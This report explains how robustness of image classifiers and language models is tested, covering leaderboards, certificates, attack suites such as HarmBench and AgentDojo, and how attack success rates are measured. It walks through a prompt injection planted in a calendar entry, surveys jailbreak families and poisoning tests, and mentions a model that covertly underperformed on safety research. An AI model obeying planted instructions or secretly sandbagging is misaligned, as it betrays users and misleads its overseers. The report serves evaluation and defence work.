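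Testers can trace the curve by repeating an attack at many limits, or by running an attack like FAB that looks for the smallest successful change to each image. The far end of the curve also helps testers check the attack itself. With no limit, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so a working attack should always succeed. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found one implementation that succeeded on only 38% to 43% of images with no limit, which points to a fault in the attack rather than a strong defence.

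A model that resists one kind of change may not resist another. Talluri describes a benchmark in which Dai and colleagues ran nine attacks at 20 strengths against 16 defended models. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

### The RobustBench figures

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also accepts results from stronger attacks. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. An ordinary classifier scored 94.78% and 0%. The best-known adversarially trained model of 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, so the record has risen by about 30 points. The current leader trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. Attacks still succeed on about a fifth of the images that this model would otherwise classify correctly.

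On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top model on RobustBench has an accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top model has an accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12% at the smaller limit of 4/255. These figures were current in July 2026, when Bunzel noted that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024.

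The leaderboard is an incomplete record of the field. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, well above the leader in Bunzel's data. RobustBench also generally excludes defences that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation while classifying. Its developers found that these defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust.

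AutoAttack can overstate the robustness of even the permitted models. RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 75.28% under AutoAttack but at 73.10% under an attack adapted to it, which moves it from first place to second. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone and so still calls MeanSparse the most robust model on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet leader uses the same method, and its 62.12% is also an AutoAttack figure, so it may be slightly too high. The jagged classifier's score has fallen from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40%, mainly because testers restarted Square Attack 30 times.

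Shortcuts that save computation make published figures harder to compare. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested models on a fixed quarter of the CIFAR-10 images, and its results were about half a point higher than those on RobustBench. That difference is larger than the gap between some neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

Robustness also lowers accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where he knew the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same network design, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate, depending on the dataset and limit. On ImageNet the average gap was 8.5 points. These averages include old and weak defences, and Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from different published sources, so the true loss for a new model could be smaller. Still, a company that reads "79% accurate, 62% robust" should also know that the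 best ordinary ImageNet model in his comparison reached 91%.

### Noise, fog and shifted data

To stress a model, testers apply noise, blur, fog or heavy compression to a fixed set of images at several strengths and measure accuracy on each version, without having to search for the worst change. The standard collections are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. RobustBench later added ImageNet-3DCC, partly because developers might have tuned existing models to ImageNet-C. ImageNet-3DCC has 12 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, or 60 versions of each image. It accounts for the geometry of the scene, so fog, for example, can thicken with distance. It also simulates poor focus, camera movement, low light and errors in the image file.

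Adversarially trained classifiers can be less accurate than ordinary ones in conditions such as fog. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog. An ordinary classifier got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Adversarial training does help on average across the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, so it is worth reporting the result for each corruption as well as the average. Otherwise, a car's perception model that handles noise and blur better than its predecessor could appear to be an improvement even if it fails in fog.

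Synthetic corruption covers only the conditions that someone thought to simulate. To test a model on shifted data, developers collect new examples from the places, seasons, cameras or groups of people that the model will encounter, and keep them out of training. For example, a system trained on X-rays from one hospital should be tested on images from another hospital with different scanners. Developers should compare results by group, because good performance on common cases can hide failure on rare ones. If a system has several sensors, they can also switch off or delay one to see whether the others compensate.

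### Poisoning and leakage

Testing resistance to poisoning takes a lot of compute because the tester has to retrain the model. She adds poisoned examples to several copies of the training data, perhaps making up 0.1% of one copy, 1% of another and 5% of a third. She then trains a model on each copy and compares it with a model trained on clean data. For a backdoor, she measures both ordinary accuracy and how often the model gives inputs with the trigger the attacker's chosen label. A good backdoor barely affects ordinary accuracy, so an accuracy test alone would miss it. The experiment shows how the training process responds to the tester's own poison, but it can't rule out a backdoor that someone else has put into the finished model, since the tester doesn't know the trigger.

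A membership inference test checks whether a model leaks its training data. Developers divide a set of records at random and train the model on only half of them. An attacking program then predicts which records were used in training, usually by looking for unusually low loss. Overall accuracy is a poor way to score this test. Suppose there are 10,000 records of each kind, and the program flags 200 that were in the training data and 10 that were not. Its overall accuracy is only about 51%, barely better than chance. But about 95% of the records it flags were in the training data, so if the data came from a clinic for a particular disease, a flag could reveal a person's diagnosis. Testers therefore also report how many training records the program can find while raising very few false alarms.

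### Are the attacks any good?

A weak attack makes a model look robust, so testers also need to know how good their attacks are. AttackBench compares 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine networks and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each attack gets at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For every image, Cinà and colleagues record the smallest successful change that any attack found. These records together form an imaginary best attack, and each real attack receives an optimality score:

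optimality = (Aε₀ − S) / (Aε₀ − S*)

A is the model's ordinary accuracy, and ε₀ is the perturbation limit at which the best attack reduces robust accuracy to zero. S is the area under the robust accuracy curve for the attack being scored, and S* is the same area for the best attack. An attack that matches the best one everywhere scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial examples up to ε₀ scores 0%. For example, if A is 0.9 and ε₀ is 0.1, then Aε₀ is 0.09. If the best attack leaves an area of 0.03 and another leaves 0.05, the second scores (0.09 − 0.05)/(0.09 − 0.03), or 67%. The final score is an average over several models.

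No attack scored 100%, which supports the practice of combining several. More worryingly, the same attack could score well in one software library and poorly in another. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 limit, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, but the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART, not to be confused with Auto-ART) scored about 26%. By default, the original restarted only once, while ART's version restarted five times and used up its passes before exploring smaller changes. The low score reflects ART's default settings under a fixed budget, and the same code would probably do better with one restart or more computation. Under an ℓ∞ limit the gap was much smaller, with 97.5% for the original and 77.5% for ART's version.

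An attack's original code is not always the best choice. On ImageNet with an ℓ∞ limit, the original APGD scored 39.1%, while the AdvLib library's version scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used the DLR loss. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that someone could certify a model as robust after testing it with a weak attack, leaving its users exposed. Testers can reduce this risk by first running a library's attack on a public model with a known robust accuracy. If it can't reproduce the known figure, they should fix the attack before testing a new model.

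Many of these tools are also no longer under active development. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) reports on 28 open-source projects. On 21 January 2026, only five had received a change to their main code in the previous 180 days, 22 were inactive, and one had been archived by its owner. The estimated median time from a project's first change to inactivity was 40.6 months.

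The inactive projects include AutoAttack and two of the best-known attack libraries, Foolbox and CleverHans. CleverHans has more than 6,400 stars on GitHub, so popularity doesn't guarantee upkeep. Inactivity matters less for AutoAttack, because its formulas don't go out of date and a fixed version makes results comparable across years. However, a change in the software it depends on could stop it from running, and it won't gain new attacks. Active development doesn't guarantee good results either, since ART is one of the five active projects. The tools also have gaps in coverage, because 89% of the attacks they support are evasion attacks, and far fewer involve poisoning or copying a model.

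### When can a proof replace a test?

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a given image will alter the classifier's answer. The share of test images that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

The two bounds can be very close. RobustBench includes a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, which leaves only 40 of the 10,000 test images in doubt. For a classifier of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein give a proven figure of 93.32% and an AutoAttack result of 93.96%. In cases like these, better attacks could find few additional failures within the stated limit. But the small CIFAR-10 network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and the leading model, which has no such proof, withstands attacks on more than twice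 as many images.

Formal verification produces certificates by calculating what a network can output over a whole range of inputs. In the toy classifier, if each pixel of (0.50, 0.40) may change by up to 0.05, then a lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and 10a − 4.7 lies between −0.2 and 0.8. Since b is at most 0.45, their product is at least −0.09, and m is at least 0.21. The classifier therefore answers "stop sign" for every permitted image, and none of them has to be tested. At a limit of 0.10, the same calculation gives a lowest value of −0.05 for m, so the proof fails, and PGD has already found an image that the classifier gets wrong.

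In a deep network, the ranges soon become too wide, because simple interval arithmetic doesn't track how quantities are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, it places x − x between −1 and 1, although x − x is always 0. Verifiers get tighter bounds by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off, and the network's behaviour is simple once every unit's state is fixed. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. A verifier tries to rule out large groups of combinations at once, and reports "undecided" if it runs out of time.

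Verification therefore works best on small networks with few inputs. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks designed to prevent collisions between drones and other aircraft. Each network had 300 such units and five inputs, such as the distance and heading of the other aircraft. Verifiers can now handle some much larger image classifiers, but mainly when the permitted change is tiny or the developer has trained the network to make proofs easier. The verifiable CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has only five layers. Verifiers can also be wrong. Talluri notes that He and colleagues found bugs in three established ones.

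Randomized smoothing works with large networks because it doesn't look inside them. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an image, with standard deviation σ for each number, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that this answer can't change if the attacker's change has an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

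where p₁ is the probability of the most common answer, p₂ is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice, the developer usually assumes the worst case, in which all the other answers belong to a single class. Then p₂ is 1 − p₁, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

This holds because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap. If the classifier answers "cat" for a share p₁ of one image's noisy copies, it must also answer "cat" for at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ) of the noisy copies of any image at distance r. This lower bound stays above one half until r reaches R. For example, with σ = 0.25 and p₁ = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 2.33 and R is about 0.58.

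The developer can only estimate p₁ from a sample, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Suppose she runs 100,000 noisy copies of one image and the network labels them all "cat". At 99.9% confidence, she can conclude only that p₁ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p₁ but makes the image harder to recognise. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it gives no guarantee if the product runs the original network once per image to save time.

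A radius of 0.58 excludes some barely visible changes. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by adding 3/255 to each of its 3,072 numbers is barely visible, but it produces an ℓ2 change of √3,072 × 3/255, or about 0.65. The leaderboard's ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel can produce an even larger change, although a person would see the same object. The classifier may well handle all of these changes correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

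Some certificates cover rotation or brightness instead, but the developer must first describe the permitted changes mathematically. That is fairly easy for a drone's five inputs, where a proof can replace the attack suite for the properties it covers. It is much harder for a car's camera, because no one has a formula for every image that a snowy road can produce.

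## How do attack suites for language models and agents work?

The gradient search that works well on image classifiers works poorly on language models, because an attacker can't change text by tiny amounts the way they can change a pixel's brightness. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, so an attacker can only swap one token for another. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on language models, adds a string of tokens to a request. It uses the gradient to estimate which swaps would make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats the process.

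Using the gradient to choose GCG's token swaps may work no better than choosing them at random. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with ordinary GCG and with a version that picked its swaps at random. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and ordinary GCG about 25%.

Attacks on language models also have no natural limit on how much the input can change. A limit such as 8/255 makes sense for images because a slightly altered stop sign should still be classified as a stop sign. A chatbot should refuse certain requests however the user words them, so a limit on rewording would exclude real attacks.

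Finally, the tester has to define failure, and whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the user gains nothing. An answer can also be harmful in intent but useless, such as a faulty keylogger (a program that secretly records what someone types). *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a success for the attacker, to measure a model's safeguards separately from its programming skill. A tester who wanted to estimate real damage would have to check whether the program runs.

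### One test case, from goal to report

An attack suite for language models consists of goals, an attack generator, a target, a judge and a report. One test case from Hofer and colleagues' study shows how these parts work together. The study used *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces for agents.

The test pairs the attacker's goal with an ordinary user task. For example, a user asks who else is invited to a networking event on 26 May, while the attacker wants the agent to email a short greeting to an address she chose. The greeting stands in for something more harmful to send, such as a confidential file. This substitution may make the attack look easier than it is in practice, since Debenedetti and colleagues found that injections rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code.

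The attack generator writes the text that the attacker plants, in this case inside the event's calendar entry. In two successful attacks, GCG surrounded the attacker's instruction with near-gibberish, while a language model wrote a fake urgent order from an administrator.

The target is the whole agent, including its system prompt and tools. It receives the user's question, calls the calendar tool and gets back the entry containing the planted text. In this example, it replied that it would send the email. Results can differ between a bare model and a finished product. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.

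The judge is a short program that compares the simulated workplace before and after the test. The attack succeeded if the agent sent the right message to the attacker's address. The agent's reply would be weaker evidence, because language models' replies sometimes describe actions they haven't taken. Another program checks whether the user got a correct answer about the guests. Debenedetti and colleagues used code for these checks because a good injection might hijack a language model acting as judge as well as the agent.

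The report combines the results of many such cases. Hofer and colleagues chose 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal, searched four separate times for an attack on each pair, and tried each resulting attack six times. The networking event therefore accounts for 24 of the 1,920 results for each method and target. A good report also records the full conversations and the exact version of the target, so that an engineer can read a failure and try to reproduce it.

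### Families of attack

Many automated attacks disguise a request. A program may translate, misspell or encode it, or put it in an image, to try to get it past the model's safety training and filters in a form the model can still understand. Other attacks change the framing, for instance by presenting the request as fiction, claiming authority or using persuasion techniques. Multi-turn attacks begin with harmless questions and move gradually towards the goal. Long-input attacks fill the conversation with so much material that the safeguards weaken. GCG and similar methods search for strings that work even though they mean nothing to people. Indirect prompt injections can use most of the same techniques, but they have to compete with the user's instructions for control of the agent.

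A program can easily combine these techniques. With 400 goals, ten disguises and five framings, it can produce 20,000 prompts, though most of them will be near-copies of one another.

Simple disguises are much less effective against the best models than they used to be. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports on four families of automated attack against Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The models almost completely resisted fixed disguises, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adjusted to the target's replies.

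### What the main suites contain

Suites differ in how much their designers fix in advance. HarmBench supplies a list of harmful goals, and AgentDojo supplies both goals and simulated workplaces. The scanner garak (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, *garak*, 2024) comes with ready-made attacks and judges. Microsoft's PyRIT (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, *PyRIT*, 2024) mainly provides components for testers to assemble. GCG and Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) are methods that search for a new attack during the test, and testers can use them inside the other suites.

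| Suite or method | Size | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 goals, and 18 attack methods at launch | From a single query per goal to 20 minutes of GPU time per attack | Queries, or the model's parameters for gradient attacks |
| AgentDojo | 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, in 629 combinations | About $35 for a full run on GPT-4o in 2024 | Queries |
| garak | More than 190 probes, some with thousands of prompts | Free software, plus five answers per prompt by default | Queries for most probes |
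| PyRIT | Chosen by the tester, up to hundreds of goals or more | Free software, plus calls to the target and often to attacking and judging models | Queries |
| GCG | About 200,000 candidate strings per search | About 1.5 hours on one high-end GPU | The model's parameters |
| TAP | About 100 candidate attacks per search | About 0.6 hours, plus calls to two other models | Queries |

The GCG and TAP figures are for Hofer and colleagues' attacks on single test cases. Searching for one attack that works across many tasks took them about 22 hours with GCG and 2.4 hours with TAP.

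#### HarmBench

HarmBench has 400 text goals and 110 that involve an image. Mazeika and colleagues tried to leave out requests that many people make for good reasons, such as how to write encryption software. They also wanted goals where a model would help more than a search engine, so some include background material, such as a profile of a voter to target with tailored misinformation. In a small test with ten-minute Google searches, one researcher found answers to half of the goals sampled from AdvBench, an older collection, and to none of the sampled HarmBench goals with background material.

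A test has three steps. An attack method turns each goal into one or more prompts, the target answers them, and a judge determines whether each answer carries out the goal. For most goals, the judge is a language model trained by Mazeika and colleagues. They checked that it correctly classifies difficult cases, such as an answer that begins with a refusal and then complies, or a harmful answer to a different request. For copyright goals, a program checks whether the answer contains the protected text.

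The 2024 scores are out of date, since the 33 models were of the Llama 2 and GPT-4 generation. But the comparison still influences testing because it showed that every attack did badly against at least one model and that no model held up against all the attacks. A suite with only one attack method can therefore make a weak model look strong.

HarmBench does not test agents with tools. It also generates each answer deterministically, so it misses prompts that fail once but might work if repeated. Because anyone can download the goals, developers may have trained their models on them, deliberately or not. Newer collections are much larger. The 2026 study of Anthropic's models used 7,826 goals, about 15 times as many as HarmBench.

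#### AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and AgentDojo pairs every task with every goal in the same environment. The office suite, for example, has 40 tasks and six goals, which gives 240 of the 629 test cases.

The suite scores both the user's task and the attacker's, because an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing. In the original tests, Command R+ had the lowest attack success rate, about 1%, but it completed only a quarter of the users' tasks even without an attack. GPT-4o completed 69% without an attack and 50% under attack, and attacks on it succeeded in 48% of cases. At the time, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions either.

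Scores also depend on which tasks the designers chose. One defence made the agent select its tools before it read any outside material, which cut attack success to 7.5%. This worked because many of the user tasks only required reading, while the attacker's goal required sending or changing something. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so the defence couldn't prevent it. A product whose users mostly ask it to send messages or make payments might benefit much less.

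AgentDojo misses attacks that unfold over a long session, such as an injection that tells the agent to wait until the user gives it a task with the right tools. It also gives agents little reason to follow instructions in outside material, though real users sometimes want this, for example when they ask an agent to install a program by following its setup guide. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard model that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, therefore uses a newer suite, AgentDyn, alongside AgentDojo. AgentDyn has longer tasks in areas such as shopping and GitHub, and it includes helpful third-party instructions, so a defence that blocks every outside instruction would lose points. The paper also uses AgentHarm, in which the user is the attacker and asks the agent to carry out a harmful multi-step task, such as fraud.

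Test results from one environment can't substitute for results from another. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. External suites help compare models from different developers, and Anthropic reports results from one by the security company Gray Swan. In June, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark.

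#### garak and PyRIT

garak works like the scanners that look for open ports on a computer network. The tester names a target, and garak sends it prompts from a collection of probes, each of which looks for one kind of weakness. A detector then checks each answer. The collection goes well beyond jailbreaks and prompt injection. One probe, for instance, checks whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist, since an attacker could publish malware under the invented name. The detector for this probe looks the name up in the public package index.

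According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, an output row ending in "840/840" means that all 840 answers seemed acceptable. At the default setting of five answers per prompt, they came from 168 prompts. Some of these answers may still be unacceptable, because some detectors only look for telltale phrases. Derczynski and colleagues warn that such detectors recognise a single known problem and miss new ones. They also acknowledge that fixed probes cover only a small part of what a user might type, so garak also includes adaptive probes. One of these is an attacking model trained on conversations that had previously led other models to misbehave.

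PyRIT leaves more to the tester, who chooses goals, a target, converters that disguise prompts, a scorer that acts as the judge, and an orchestrator that selects what to send next. A memory component records each prompt before and after conversion. Microsoft's own testers had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations by 2024. In an early demonstration, GPT-4o played the attacker in Gandalf, a game in which a chatbot guards a password, and won the first four of ten levels. PyRIT has since become easier to use. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page lists ready-made scenarios and a graphical interface for human testers, and Microsoft (2025) built the toolkit into a hosted service with more than 20 attack strategies.

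The main gap concerns agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) notes that PyRIT doesn't itself model an agent's state, permissions or use of tools. PyRIT can show that a model agrees to delete a database, but the tester needs a realistic copy of the system to find out whether the deletion would go through.

NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes tests with another scanner, promptfoo, on a deliberately weak chatbot. Ordinary users were allowed only to check the weather, while administrators could also fetch documents and send email. But the application enforced this rule only by telling the model who the user was. In these tests, the chatbot sometimes fetched documents for ordinary users. The best remedy is a permission check in the application's code, which would work regardless of what anyone said to the model.

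NVISO's results also show the limits of a small run. The scanner reported that 93.33% of tests passed, but a manual review found one failure it had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. These percentages imply only 15 tests. When NVISO added a strategy that refined its attacks over several attempts, the pass rate fell to 73.3%, or two more failures. The refinement may well have made the attacks more effective, but a difference of two failures in 15 tests could also be chance.

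### AI models as attackers

TAP uses one language model to write attacks and another to judge them. The attacking model proposes several candidates, a program tries each on the target, and the judge scores the replies from 1 to 10. The program keeps the highest-scoring candidates and returns their scores and the target's replies to the attacking model, which writes variations. This continues until a candidate scores high enough or the budget runs out.

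On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in 45% of trials and GCG in 23%, although GCG had full access to the model and tried about 2,000 times as many candidates. Against GPT-5, a far stronger model from 2025, TAP succeeded in fewer than 5% of trials. Strings that GCG found on Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. So a developer can't learn much about a frontier model by replaying gradient attacks found on a small open one.

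Other attackers learn from a whole batch of results. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and ran each 50 times against a simulated application. They then looked for pairs of attacks with similar wording but very different success rates. GPT-4o used these pairs to write additions to the attack generator's instructions, and the next batch succeeded more often. The improvement was smaller when they ran each attack only once, because a lucky success looked the same as a reliable one. GPT-4o served as the attacker, the target and the judge, so the method might work less well on an unfamiliar target.

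The obvious benefit of AI attackers is scale. The 2026 study of Anthropic's models involved hundreds of thousands of attempts. At five minutes each, 200,000 attempts would take one person about eight working years. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's testing team, adds that many attempts help estimate how often a failure occurs, which a few manual attempts can't do.

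Variety is harder to achieve because an attacking model may keep rewording the same idea. In 2025, Rando and colleagues judged that people still found more serious failures than automated methods. That may change as attacking models improve. Hofer and colleagues looked for a single injection that would work across many tasks on Qwen3-4B. TAP succeeded in 11% of trials with GPT-5-mini as the attacker and 45% with GPT-5. A report should therefore name the attacking model, and developers should replace it as better ones appear.

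OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by repeating jailbreaks from earlier testing and then running new rounds with its latest internal attackers. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A judge model's mistakes can raise or lower the measured attack success rate. Hofer and colleagues compared TAP's judge with AgentDojo's code checks on attacks against Qwen3-4B. The judge caught every real success, but only 52% of the attacks it marked as successful had worked. The code checks determined the final success rate, so these false positives did not inflate it. They probably lowered it, because the search could stop at a failed attack before finding one that worked. If the judge had also determined the final score, the model would have looked much more vulnerable than it was.

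In the study of Anthropic's models, five judge models reviewed every apparent success, and at least four had to agree before it counted. This removes many false alarms but can't recover successes that the original judge missed, so someone should also read a sample of the attacks recorded as failures.

An attacker model may also fail to produce an attack. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, 37% of the results were initially empty injections and another 10% were written refusals. Some injections included a warning to the target that they were malicious. Changes to the attacker's instructions and the scoring cut the combined share of empty injections and refusals from about 47% to 23%. A tester who counted these cases as failed attacks would overestimate the target's robustness.

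An attacking model's lack of effort may be harder to notice than a refusal. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Testers can check for this by planting a known weakness in a copy of the target and seeing whether the attacking model finds it. They can also give the same goals to another developer's model and, if that model succeeds much more often, investigate why.

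## What does an attack success rate measure, and when can two be compared?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the result of one test, but people usually quote it to support a broader claim, such as that a new model is safer than the old one or that one jailbreak works better than another.

For that purpose, an ASR is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define what it estimates as the probability that an attack reaches its goal. This probability has a definite value only when the tester has specified:

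- a distribution of goals, meaning what attackers might ask for and how often
- a success criterion, which settles whether a response counts as harmful
- the attack conditions, such as the attacker's access, the model's settings and the number of attempts

If G is a goal drawn from the distribution, R is the model's response under those conditions, and s(R, G) equals 1 when the response meets the criterion, the true rate is

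a = P(s(R, G) = 1)

A real test only approximates this. A list of perhaps 100 requests represents the distribution, and a judge applies the criterion, sometimes wrongly.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the tests measure both validly. They give a medical parallel in which a researcher compares three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one. More patients survive two years than three, so the new drug could look better even if it did nothing, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix the comparison.

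Attack success rates (ASRs) for different kinds of harm are often hard to compare. If a model's ASR is 60% for fraud and 30% for weapons, the fraud requests may have been easier. The comparison would make sense if both sets were samples of what users ask, because the two rates would then measure how often the model complies with each kind of request in real use.

### One attempt or 392

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues presented a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how random a model's output is. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for the gradient attack GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

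Chouldechova and colleagues examined the procedure behind each figure. Generation Exploitation drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one. GCG took 500 steps to improve the string it adds to a request, but then drew only one response. So 0.89 is roughly the probability that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 is the probability that a single response does.

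If every response to a request has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1% and K = 392, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 98%. An attack that almost always fails on a single attempt can therefore have an ASR close to 100%. A fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced during optimization and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. GCG might still have lost, but we can't tell from the published figures.

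Sampling a model repeatedly can produce a high attack success rate (ASR) without any jailbreak. In a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Junjie Chu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B Chat was among the safest models. The best method reached an ASR of 0.88 on it, and most stayed below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model the same 160 requests with no jailbreak, drew 50 responses to each, and got an ASR of 0.83. They used a different judge, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable. They also set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 2.0, far higher than most products use.

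In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked the same model 50 harmful questions 100 times each, at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. A language model judge found no successes with one response per question, but with 100 it found at least one success for half of the questions. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the share at about 42%. A new jailbreak that gets 100 attempts should therefore have to beat asking the plain question 100 times, as well as asking it once.

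Two models with the same one-attempt ASR can also have very different ASRs when attempts are repeated. Suppose each response from model A has a 2% chance of being harmful, whatever the request, while model B always responds harmfully to 2% of requests and never to the rest. Both have a one-attempt ASR of 2%, but with 50 attempts per request, A's rises to 64% and B's stays at 2%. Freenor and colleagues, who ran each attack 50 times, therefore recommend looking at the whole distribution of success rates as well as the average.

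The threat model determines how many attempts to count. An attacker who plants one email in a stranger's inbox may get only one attempt, while someone running a model on their own computer can make many. VentureBeat reported that single prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, in a graphical interface without additional safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the success rate reached 78.6% within 200 attempts. Both figures are correct, but comparing either with a rival model's rate for ten attempts would be misleading. A later section covers the harder problem of predicting the rate for much larger numbers of attempts.

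ASR also depends on the attack's settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites a request in light of the target's replies. They tried nine configurations, combining three sets of instructions for the attacking model with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. On the small model Mistral-7B, the best configuration had an ASR of 69%, and the average was about 40%. Across all nine, 88% of the requests succeeded under at least one configuration. Some of the gain from 69% to 88% may come from the extra attempts, since Maple and colleagues did not test repeating the best configuration. Still, a researcher who tunes her own attack but runs a rival's at a single default setting is comparing a best case with something closer to an average one.

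Changing the test settings can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an attack that rewrites requests had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for one that wraps them in a science-fiction story. The rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 responses per request and the story attack was allowed one. When both were allowed up to five, the story attack had the higher success rate, 66% to 16%. The rewriting attack also had fewer starting points in the second test, so the number of responses may explain only part of the reversal.

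### How the judge's mistakes change the rate

Two tests with the same goals and attempts can still give misleading results if the judge makes mistakes. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge catches, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share a of all responses, and the judge counts TPR × a of them. Failures make up the remaining 1 − a, and the judge adds FPR × (1 − a) of those. This gives

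expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. For one system, the judge catches 76% of real successes and miscounts 16% of failures as successes. For the other, it catches 90% and miscounts 30%. A report that gave only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference in errors. In practice, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for a harmful answer, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

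False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose the true ASR is 1%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. Of 10,000 responses, 100 are real successes, and the judge catches 90 of them. It also counts 198 of the 9,900 failures as successes. The measured ASR is 288 in 10,000, or 2.9%, and about two thirds of the measured successes are false. If the developer then halves the true ASR to 0.5%, the measured ASR falls by only about 15%, to 2.4%.

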